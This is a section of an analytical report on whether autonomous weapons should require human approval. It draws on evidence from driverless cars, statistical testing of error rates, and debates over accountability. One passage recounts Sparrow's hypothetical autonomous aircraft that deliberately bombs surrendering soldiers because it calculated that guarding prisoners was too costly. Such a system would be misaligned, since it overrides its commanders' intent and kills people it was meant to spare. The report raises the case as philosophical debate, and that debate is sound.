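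The rule makes sense partly because the controller didn't know what instructions the crews had received from the system. It also depends on both aircraft transmitting their heights and both crews wanting to avoid a collision, as was the case here. In air defence, an approaching military aircraft may meet neither condition. A mistaken instruction to climb is also usually harmless, while a mistaken missile launch can kill everyone on an airliner.

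### Partial automation and the supervising driver

In a partly automated car, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over. The driver supervises the software much as the sailor at the Phalanx console supervises the weapon, but may have to do so for hours.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). In insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars, emergency braking and collision warnings reduced damage to other vehicles, but adding partial automation did not reduce it significantly further.

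Police crash records do not clearly contradict this. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and Rogues with partial automation had 62 per cent fewer. But the researcher, Jessica Cicchino, found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers had little reason to use the system. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights.

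A comparison of weapons could mislead in the same way. If the units that receive autonomous weapons first also have better cameras and more training, they may kill fewer civilians whether or not a human chooses the targets. Cicchino could identify the role of the headlights because she had thousands of crashes to sort by road and light. IIHS acknowledges that the cars were five to 11 years old and that newer systems may do better. The researchers also could not tell whether the automation was on when a car crashed.

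American investigators have repeatedly found that drivers supervise driver assistance systems badly. NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system had contributed to two fatal crashes, as Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported.

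Even an attentive supervisor needs timely warning. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which Teslas were using the more advanced Full Self-Driving software and sun glare or something in the air, such as dust, had impaired the cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that the agency is also investigating 62 complaints about Teslas using this software running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. These counts don't show that the systems are more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out how far the cars had driven without a crash.

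In the best-documented failure of supervision, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It didn't calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless braking. The safety operator had been looking at her phone, and prosecutors later charged her.

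Uber's software would have killed Herzberg even without a supervisor, so her death isn't evidence that human control leads to more deaths. Her death does show how little a supervisor may add. In the earlier formula, *c* is zero when the supervisor isn't watching.

Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted its own automatic emergency brake, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash for the investigation, and the brake prevented the crash in 17 of them. An ordinary driver with an automatic brake was probably the safest arrangement available that night.

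### Driverless taxis and the cost of waiting

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Of the three arrangements, this is the closest to advance limits, because Waymo decides beforehand where the cars may drive. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

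| Crashes involving | Driverless cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human figure for all injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

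The choice of which human drivers to compare against may matter more. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and many who drive old cars without automatic brakes. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo acknowledges this, but says nobody has reliable figures for how far such drivers travel.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The company also offers its data for download so that others can check the results. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued that driverless cars haven't yet driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people. About 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023, when Americans drove roughly 3.2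 trillion miles, so at the national rate one would expect three or four deaths in 271 million miles. Chance alone could double or halve a number that small, so Koopman's argument still has some support.

Counting crashes can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Even so, a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is too large to dismiss. It is the best evidence in any of these cases that a machine can do better than people at a whole task without constant human supervision.

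If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, delaying their use means more people die. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, modelled how many. They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Under many different assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve, waiting nearly always led to more deaths, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

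A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose drivers kill 40,000 people a year and automated cars could take over a tenth of all driving. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90 per cent safer would save 3,600. If the better cars will arrive in ten years anyway, starting now saves 4,000 lives before then. Starting early saves fewer lives overall only if it delays the better cars. If a terrible crash turned the public against automated cars and delayed the better ones by two years, the delay would lead to 6,400 more deaths, which is more than the 4,000 the early start had prevented.

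The argument for starting early requires the machine to be better than people from the start, at least on average. With autonomous weapons, this is often disputed. A driverless taxi also mostly replaces journeys that someone would have driven anyway, but an autonomous weapon may carry out attacks that nobody would otherwise have made. Starting early could then add deaths even if each attack were slightly less likely to hit the wrong person.

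### Enemies, records and the cost of a mistake

Hardly anyone on the road is trying to deceive the car. If software misreads one scene in 10,000, a car will meet such a scene about that often, but an enemy who discovers the scene can recreate it in front of every weapon. Protesters in San Francisco exploited a similar weakness in 2023, when they immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This was inconvenient but fairly safe. An enemy would look for a way to make an air-defence gun stop just before a raid, or fire on its own side. Sun glare has been enough to defeat Tesla's cameras, and armies can obscure a camera's view with smoke whenever they want.

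Road crashes are also much easier to count. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and injured people usually come to someone's attention. A military rarely knows how many civilians its forces could have attacked and didn't, and some of the dead remain unidentified. But a ship's radar can record every missile and aircraft that comes within range, so a navy could calculate error rates for its guns much as Waymo does for its cars. Road crashes can also go uncounted, and NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of the crashes the agency was investigating.

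A mistaken stop usually does little harm, so automatic brakes can act on a low probability that someone is in the way. Suppose braking for nothing kills someone once in 10,000 times, while failing to brake for a pedestrian kills one time in ten. Under the firing rule from the first section, the car should brake once there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that someone is there. In practice, the threshold has to be higher, because drivers would switch off brakes that kept stopping for shadows. The threshold for the air-defence system in the first section was 75 per cent. Automatic brakes can therefore save many lives with recognition software that would be far too unreliable for firing a missile.

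If a driverless car's software can't resolve a situation, stopping also usually gives remote staff time to help. A weapon searching for targets can likewise hold fire until an operator responds, provided it has a radio link, but a gun defending a ship doesn't have time to wait.

The public can inspect much of the road record because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. However, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in federal records limit what outsiders can learn about those deaths. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, wrote in a June letter that Tesla appeared to have promoted its software with misleading safety statistics. Militaries release less, and the Pentagon has so far withheld all of its investigation of the Minab school strike. A claim that a weapon does better than soldiers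 may be true, but the public cannot currently examine it as closely as Waymo's safety claims.

The table applies the first three of these differences to five military tasks.

| Task | Can an enemy deceive the sensor? | Can a military count the chances to go wrong? | What does acting by mistake cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulling up an aircraft before it hits the ground | Hardly, though jamming may disturb navigation | Yes, from flight records | Usually a spoiled manoeuvre |
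| Blocking an attack on a listed hospital | Seldom, if the software only compares coordinates | Yes, from strike plans | A delayed or lost attack |
| Firing at a fast missile over empty sea | Yes, with decoys | Mostly, from radar records | Usually only ammunition |
| Firing at aircraft in shared airspace | Yes, with false radio replies or civilian routes | Partly, if someone later identifies the aircraft | Possibly everyone on an airliner |
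| Choosing people or vehicles to attack on the ground | Yes, with disguise or decoys | Rarely | Civilian deaths that may never come to light |

Pulling up an aircraft and blocking an attack closely resemble automatic braking. Firing a gun at a missile over empty sea resembles it in the ways that matter most, because the danger is immediate and a mistake usually kills nobody, though decoys make the task harder. Firing the same gun in shared airspace requires much stronger evidence. Choosing targets on the ground is so different that we can't learn much about it from Waymo's record, however good that record becomes. Militaries can already automate the tasks that resemble braking, using supervision and limits set in advance.

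## Whether a claim of better performance can be checked

The argument against requiring human approval works only if the machine makes fewer lethal mistakes than people do. Supporters of human control reply that hardly anyone can confirm this, because the developer and the military hold nearly all the evidence, and armed forces publish much less about their weapons than Waymo does about its cars.

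States make such claims without offering figures. In September 2026 Russia's delegate told the committee preparing the review conference that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" for humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. In the same statement, the delegate opposed any new restrictions on them. Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots* responds to the claim of greater precision by noting that people made similar arguments for landmines and cluster munitions before treaties banned them. That is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that it is false.

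### How many trials it takes

Suppose a machine wrongly attacks a share *p* of the harmless contacts it meets. The chance that it makes no wrongful attack in *n* independent trials with harmless contacts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a machine with an error rate of exactly *p* would pass them all only one time in 20. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* has to be about 3, so they need about 3/*p* trials.

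Showing that a machine's error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If the machine makes an error during those trials, the test needs more.

| Wrongful attacks during the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

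A good machine can easily fail the version of the test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to do this. Waymo had almost covered that distance by June 2026 while carrying passengers, though it had some serious crashes. A weapon can't build up a record in war in the same way without endangering the people it should spare.

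Showing that a machine performs better than people also takes more trials than showing that it stays below a fixed limit. Suppose crews wrongly attack one harmless contact in 1,000 and the machine one in 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the same level of confidence, testers would need about 37,000 trials of the machine and as many of the crews. If each crew trial took 18 minutes, like the scenarios in the 1993 naval experiment, the crew trials alone would take more than 11,000 hours.

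### Why trials seldom resemble war

All these numbers hold only if the trials contain the same mix of situations as real use, and an enemy can change that mix on purpose. A machine might err once in 10,000 ordinary scenes but half the time in scenes that contain a particular disguise. If the disguise almost never turns up in trials, the machine will pass. If the enemy then puts the disguise into one wartime scene in 100, the error rate rises to about one in 200, about 50 times the rate measured in trials.

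American policy, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), requires autonomous weapons to work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". But testers can only try the countermeasures they think of.

Battlefields contain many scenes that are rare elsewhere, even when an enemy does not deliberately create them. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings describes software that failed to recognise a school bus, a scooter or a fire engine in an unusual pose. She writes that drivers rarely see a bus on its side, but that such poses are typical of a battlefield. Newer software probably copes better with overturned buses, but its developers still have to know which other scenes to check. The software's reported confidence may not reveal its failures, since the Air Force program that failed with an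 unfamiliar sensor still reported high confidence.

Software updates cause a different difficulty, because the old results describe an earlier version of the program. A military that updated its software every month and discarded all earlier results would need about 100 new error-free trials a day to keep showing an error rate below one in 1,000. Discarding all the old evidence would be excessive, since most updates change little and some fix known faults. But even a small change to the recognition software can introduce a new mistake, and nobody can rule this out without repeating at least some of the trials.

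The hardest problem is often that nobody knows which targets were really military. In a war, that information usually comes from the same intelligence that chose the targets. The database behind the Minab strike listed the school as part of a military compound, so testers who scored a machine against that database would have marked an attack on the school as correct. If 5 per cent of the people a database lists as fighters are civilians, a machine that always agrees with the database scores 100 per cent and still attacks civilians in one case out of 20.

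Simulation can make up for the shortage of trials, but it doesn't solve the other problems. A computer can run a million simulated attacks overnight, but if the simulated farmers never carry rifles, those runs provide no evidence about farmers who do. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends that test plans specify when and how far testers will rely on simulation, and how they will check its validity. It also recommends testing throughout a system's life and covering unusual cases in harsh conditions.

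### Errors per attack and total deaths

Even a perfectly measured error rate may not show how many people die. Suppose a force makes 1,000 attacks a year and 5 per cent of them hit civilians. It then buys autonomous weapons and makes 4,000 attacks a year, of which 2 per cent hit civilians. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of attacks that hit civilians has risen from 50 to 80.

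The overall error rate may fall even if the new weapons are no better than people at the old task. Suppose the force still makes the same 1,000 difficult attacks and still gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which is 50 errors. It also makes 3,000 easy attacks on isolated vehicles and gets 1 per cent of those wrong, which is another 30. The total is 80 errors in 4,000 attacks, again a rate of 2 per cent.

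Cost has so far limited the number of attacks. Cummings says a Tomahawk costs about $1 million and takes a lot of planning to use. The targeting computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars. If each attack becomes cheap and needs no operator, a military has little reason to save its weapons for the targets it is most sure of.

More attacks don't always mean more deaths overall, since the extra 3,000 might destroy launchers that would have fired at cities. But a claim that a weapon saves lives should then include an estimate of that benefit, which a lower error rate per attack doesn't measure.

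Missile defence mostly avoids this problem, because the attacker decides how many missiles to fire, and giving a ship a cheaper gun doesn't increase that number.

### Who tests autonomous weapons now

Drafts of the Geneva text contained testing duties that would have helped check claims of better performance, but states weakened those duties as the talks went on. The December 2025 draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would have states test their weapons and review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. It encouraged states to exchange their practices, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete "significant" because it thought the word would invite permissive readings. It also urged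 caution about testing based on "realistic simulations".

The July 2026 draft was stronger. According to the ICRC, it called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments and for targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. It also required traceability and explainability, which roughly means that investigators can reconstruct what a weapon did and why. Mexico's delegate at the United Nations talks welcomed these words as a foundation for human control and accountability.

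On 3 September, the chair told delegates that some of them did not regard the four terms as agreed legal terms, and that he had added clarifications to keep them in, according to the United Nations transcript. The late cuts that Human Rights Watch criticised removed all four, along with every reference to the design and development of weapons. By the chair's account, the text still contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood".

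That is a much looser standard than a measured error rate. A commander can understand that a weapon attacks anything resembling a tank without knowing how often it mistakes a tractor for one.

The report gives outsiders little access. Before its adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the United Nations record that nobody should read it as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. An inspector could check an error rate without most of these, but would need to choose the test cases, watch the trials and count the mistakes. States do have a good reason for secrecy, because a published list of the scenes that cause a weapon to make errors would be very useful to an enemy. A state could show the failures to inspectors with security clearance and publish only the error rates and a description of the test conditions.

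The ICRC is still calling for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported after the review conference. But talks are set to continue for two more years, so any stricter international duty to test is probably years away.

American rules, as written, are more demanding. Besides the requirement about adaptive enemies, the Congressional Research Service lists a duty to retest a weapon after any change to its operating state, including changes from machine learning. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop the attack or request input from its operator.

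The Pentagon now has fewer people to check such claims. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge new weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own trials, but they also want the weapons they are testing. The office is one of the few bodies that both has access to secret results and must report to Congress. Its work matters more as militaries buy AI faster. A study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which UNODA (2026) lists among the events at the March talks, examines how states are changing their procurement to adopt AI faster.

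### Certifying weapons in place of a control rule

Cummings agrees that someone should have to prove that a weapon performs better than people, but she doesn't want a general rule on human control. She considers "meaningful human control" too vague to be useful, since it could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away or watching it until impact under such time pressure that mistakes are likely. She instead proposes two layers of "meaningful human certification", a term Heller also uses.

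At the strategic layer of Cummings's proposal, senior people would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military would certify that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than people could in similar circumstances, and that it can respond to unexpected events and resist hacking. International standards, which don't exist yet, would set the tests. Cummings also wants to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a stronger reason to find faults early.

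She thinks the Tomahawk already meets the design standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In the strike on Minab, the two missiles apparently went where planners sent them, so a certificate for the weapon would have been accurate. It would not have protected the children in the school, because the error lay in the strategic layer, where someone should have certified that the building was still military.

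No weapon that depends on machine learning to find moving and unexpected targets could be certified yet. Cummings writes that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors, and that nobody has solved this problem for civilian systems either. She considers human control critical until engineers can test them. She therefore disagrees with supporters of the requirement mostly about what should happen after a weapon is certified, when she thinks a military would be obliged to use it.

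Arkin, who still supported a moratorium in 2020, similarly held that the weapons should outperform soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties" before it was lifted.

### Where the burden of proof should lie

Critics of human control can fairly answer that nobody has measured human error well either. If the human error rate is unknown, neither a military nor campaigners can prove whether a machine is better or worse than people. Asking for 30,000 trials of the machine and none of the crew favours current practice, even if it is poor.

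As Heller accepts, the burden of proof should still fall on the state that wants to remove human control. The people a mistake would kill can't run trials, but the state holds the data, chooses when to use the weapon, and can measure its own crews for a fair comparison, much as Lewis did for aircraft in Afghanistan.

How heavy the burden should be depends on what waiting costs and on whether anyone will notice if the machine turns out to be worse. Suppose a military thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an autonomous weapon would save 30 lives a year and a 30 per cent chance that it would cost 30. A year of trials would settle which. These are the expected results over ten years:

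| Policy | Lives saved |
| --- | --- |
| Use it at once and never find out | 120 |
| Test for a year, then use it only if it is better | 189 |
| Use it at once, find out within a year, and withdraw it if it is worse | 201 |

Using the weapon at once is the best policy if its mistakes are discovered quickly, and the worst if they aren't. A navy with good radar records would probably learn within days that its gun had fired at an airliner. A force attacking people on the ground may never learn that the men it killed were farmers, so trials before use may be its only chance to discover that the weapon makes such mistakes.

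Missile defence can also meet the burden sooner because only one of its two kinds of error, wrongful engagement, needs thousands of trials, and those don't require any firing. Failure to stop a missile needs far fewer trials because nobody expects a gun to stop 999 missiles out of 1,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it stops at least 80 per cent, testers need only 14 successes in a row, and they know each target should be attacked because they launched it themselves. To test for wrongful engagements, a ship can run the software without connecting it to the gun and record what it would have attacked. After an update, engineers can run the new version on the same recordings.

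Harmless traffic is plentiful. In July 1988, enough airliners passed through Oman's control centre that a ship able to detect them all would have recorded 3,000 in about 12 days. Most would be easy cases, though, and recording the same scheduled flight on 12 mornings would hardly provide 12 independent trials. Very few would resemble Flight 655, which headed straight for a warship in a gunfight and did not answer the radio. Testers could stage some flights like that with their own aircraft, but probably not thousands.

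A certificate for such a gun should therefore name the setting as well as the task and the software version. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that militaries have so far used systems like Phalanx mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Decades of service in such places are good evidence for letting the gun fire automatically at fast, low objects over open sea, but poor evidence of how it would perform in a busy strait. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003 suggest that crowded skies pose a similar problem.

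For attacks on people, a military could start in the same way, by running recognition software alongside soldiers or drone crews without letting it fire. It could then compare the software's choices with the crews' in every case that investigators later settled. This would be worth doing, but investigators settle only a small share of cases, mostly those in which something went visibly wrong. The enemy would also have no reason to deceive software that can't yet shoot, so the test would overstate how well the software performs. A state that wants to let a machine choose which people to attack should have to overcome both problems before it stops requiring human approval, and no state has published evidence that comes close to showing it has.

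## Accountability, and objections that hold even if machines kill fewer civilians

Even if a state published good evidence that its weapon wrongly killed fewer people than soldiers do, many supporters of human control would still object that nobody answers for a machine's mistakes. Some predict that if nobody faces punishment for a weapon's errors, the people who build and use it will take less care, and more civilians will die. Others think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, even if fewer people die that way. Better casualty figures could refute the prediction but not the moral objection, because people who hold the latter reject the fourth premise, that a rule on force should be judged by how many people die under it.

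### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but this aircraft has no pilot to charge.

Sparrow thinks none of the designers, the officer who ordered the mission or the machine itself would be a suitable defendant. If the machine learns from experience, its designers can't predict what it will do. The officer didn't order the massacre. Punishing the machine is pointless if it can't suffer. Philosophers call this absence of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap. In a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Sparrow objects that blaming the officer anyway would sometimes make officers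 fully responsible for actions they did not control.

Sparrow gives two reasons why someone should be answerable for killings in war. The first is that armies would fight far more brutally if nobody could prosecute war crimes. The second is that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", whereas respect for them requires that their relatives can learn who killed them and why. Unlike the first reason, the second doesn't concern outcomes, so it would hold even if machines reduced deaths.

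Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) applies the argument to existing law, and its version doesn't depend on machines having motives of their own. Commanders and programmers who neither intended nor foresaw an unlawful attack would usually escape conviction. Victims' families would also struggle to sue, because American law largely protects the government and its weapons contractors from such claims. Human Rights Watch thinks accountability deters future violations and gives victims redress.

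The prediction about care is partly testable, because a weapon's error rate in service reflects how carefully people built and used it. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 harmless people they meet, and a carefully made machine would wrongly attack 4. The machine's makers cut corners because they fear no penalty, so it attacks 7. The lack of accountability leads to three more wrongful attacks, but going back to soldiers would add another three. Carelessness matters to the choice between them only if it wipes out the machine's whole advantage. That could still happen after the trials, once the maker has its contract and nobody is checking.

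### What followed the human errors

The prediction also assumes that fear of punishment makes people more careful, but the authorities punished hardly anyone after several of the best-known errors.

| Error | Deaths | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | The Pentagon disciplined nobody |
| Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994 | 26 | A court-martial acquitted the only officer it tried |
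| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | Sixteen people faced administrative penalties such as reprimands, and nobody faced criminal charges |
| Uber test car in Tempe, 2018 | 1 | The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation; prosecutors did not charge Uber |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | The Pentagon punished nobody |

The captain of the Vincennes received a medal in 1990 for his time commanding the ship. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon blamed a breakdown in procedures and said there had been no negligence or misconduct.

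Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove less of a deterrent than the argument supposes, at least for honest mistakes. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns suggests that soldiers who err in battle are treated leniently partly because they are usually judged by other soldiers, who sympathise. He concludes that states should hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than soldiers, since otherwise the leniency would extend to machines. He also thinks accountability has to be possible in principle, even if it often fails in practice.

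All five cases were mistakes, while Sparrow's aircraft killed on purpose. Armies do sometimes punish deliberate killing severely. In 2013 an American court-martial sentenced Staff Sergeant Robert Bales to life in prison for murdering 16 Afghan villagers. But the errors of present weapons are more like those in the table than like the actions of Sparrow's aircraft, which killed prisoners for reasons of its own. The Molniya drone, for example, was apparently looking for something like a propane tank.

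Punishment can also make mistakes harder to prevent, because people who fear it hide what went wrong. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots report their unintentional violations to NASA. Those who report promptly usually avoid a penalty, and others learn from the reports. Heyns worries that armies will respond to a machine's errors with technical improvements instead of holding people accountable. That is a loss if accountability matters for its own sake, but the improvements might save more lives than a prosecution would.

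### The moral crumple zone

The prosecution after the Tempe crash illustrates a different danger, that the wrong person takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

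One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the design of the automation and years of relying on it had made those mistakes more likely.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. The safety operator was looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had disabled the car's own emergency brake and left her to watch the road alone for hours, and prosecutors charged only her.

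A rule requiring human approval could easily lead to the problem Sparrow describes, in which officers are blamed for what they could not control. A sailor with 14 seconds to approve a shot at what looks like a fast missile can't check much. If the target turns out to be a friendly jet, investigators will know who approved the shot, but the approval will have protected nobody. A requirement that exists mainly to close the responsibility gap may therefore give investigators someone to hold responsible without saving any lives. Holding a person responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. If they didn't, investigators should look at whoever set up the task.

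### Commanders, states and tolerated error rates

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that holds superiors liable if they knew, or should have known, about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch doubts the doctrine would work for autonomous weapons. A machine has no criminal intent, so strictly speaking there is no crime to prevent, and a commander may have no way to foresee the attack or stop it in time.

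In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller reply that people can be morally responsible for what they negligently set in motion. They compare nearly autonomous robots with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and forced them to kill. The children were not fully responsible, but Kony and his lieutenants were responsible for arming them, so there was no gap in responsibility. In the same way, a commander who sends out a robot that isn't competent to do its task is responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

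Holding the commander responsible is convincing when the commander knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unreliable. It is less convincing when a weapon has passed demanding trials and then makes a mistake that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would share responsibility in such cases through the chain of command. Heyns warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. A state could instead require one senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That officer would have a good reason to insist on better trials, but might still go to prison for an unforeseeable mistake.

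Another option is to make the state compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" along these lines. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to no-fault compensation, and objects that money alone does not assign blame or recognise that the victims were wronged.

If the aim is to reduce deaths, though, compensation could help even if nobody is blamed. In 1996, without admitting liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on Flight 655, or about $250,000 for each victim. At this rate, a weapon that wrongly killed 40 people a year would cost its owner $10 million a year, so the owner would have reason to spend up to $5 million a year to halve its errors. A rich military could afford to ignore such sums, but a state could set them higher.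 The scheme would work badly where nobody finds out that the dead were civilians.

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will deserve blame for some deaths, and argue that this is normal for engineered systems. A bridge's tolerance level is the set of conditions it must withstand. If an engineer puts too much sand in the concrete and the bridge collapses, the engineer is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is, because making every bridge strong enough would take money that could do more good elsewhere.

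For some products, investigators can't judge a single failure by itself. If regulators accept that a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug is worse than they allowed. Similarly, suppose a regulator tolerates one wrongful attack for every 1,000 harmless contacts, and a weapon meets 20,000 in a year. About 20 wrongful attacks would be within the limit. Twenty-four could easily be bad luck, but 40 would almost certainly mean that the weapon was worse than its licence allowed, and investigators should find out who was responsible.

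Unlike a malaria patient, who chooses a drug and benefits from it, a farmer in a war zone never agreed to the weapon. Simpson and Müller therefore think the crucial question is whether the weapon redistributes risk fairly. The farmer at least gains something if it makes him safer than soldiers would. But if it protects the soldiers by shifting danger onto him, a low average error rate doesn't make that fair.

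Their proposal also requires someone to measure the error rate, and the tolerance level would have to account for a realistic amount of enemy deception. A regulator who treated every successful deception as too rare to plan for, like a 300-year flood, would excuse almost any error.

### If machines clearly surpassed people

Heyns accepts that if machines clearly become better than people at targeting, a ban on full autonomy might lead to a very large number of deaths. He would still ban full autonomy when the targets are people.

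One of his reasons is that programmers decide in advance, and in the abstract, who may die. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty for everyone who meets certain criteria, which human rights bodies oppose because a judge should consider each case. The comparison is not very close. A judge has a prisoner in custody and months to decide, but a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier knowing nothing about him except his uniform, and an artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider the people in it individually.

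Heyns also argues that a machine reduces its target to an object. A person can hope, however faintly, for mercy from another person, but appealing to a machine is pointless. He also objects that the people in whose name a state kills no longer make a moral choice or live with its consequences. He fears that, over decades, societies that leave killing to machines will have less reason to prevent wars. This last point is a prediction about outcomes, so it is compatible with the fourth premise.

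Heyns's ban is narrower than it may sound. He describes a weapon that enters a building and kills one commander, whom a person has identified, and spares the civilians who would die if an aircraft bombed the building. He thinks this could count as meaningful human control, because a person chose the target and the weapon acts soon afterwards in a confined space. In this report's terms, he accepts some advance limits, and the weapon he accepts here saves lives.

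His objection also does not cover a ship's gun firing at a missile, where the argument that human control leads to more deaths is strongest. The Red Cross makes a similar distinction. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, told AFP that the risks of automatic missile defence on the high seas remain relatively limited, in an interview republished in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. Gisel objects to weapons that target people on the grounds that they reduce human beings to data. In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

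### The freedom not to shoot

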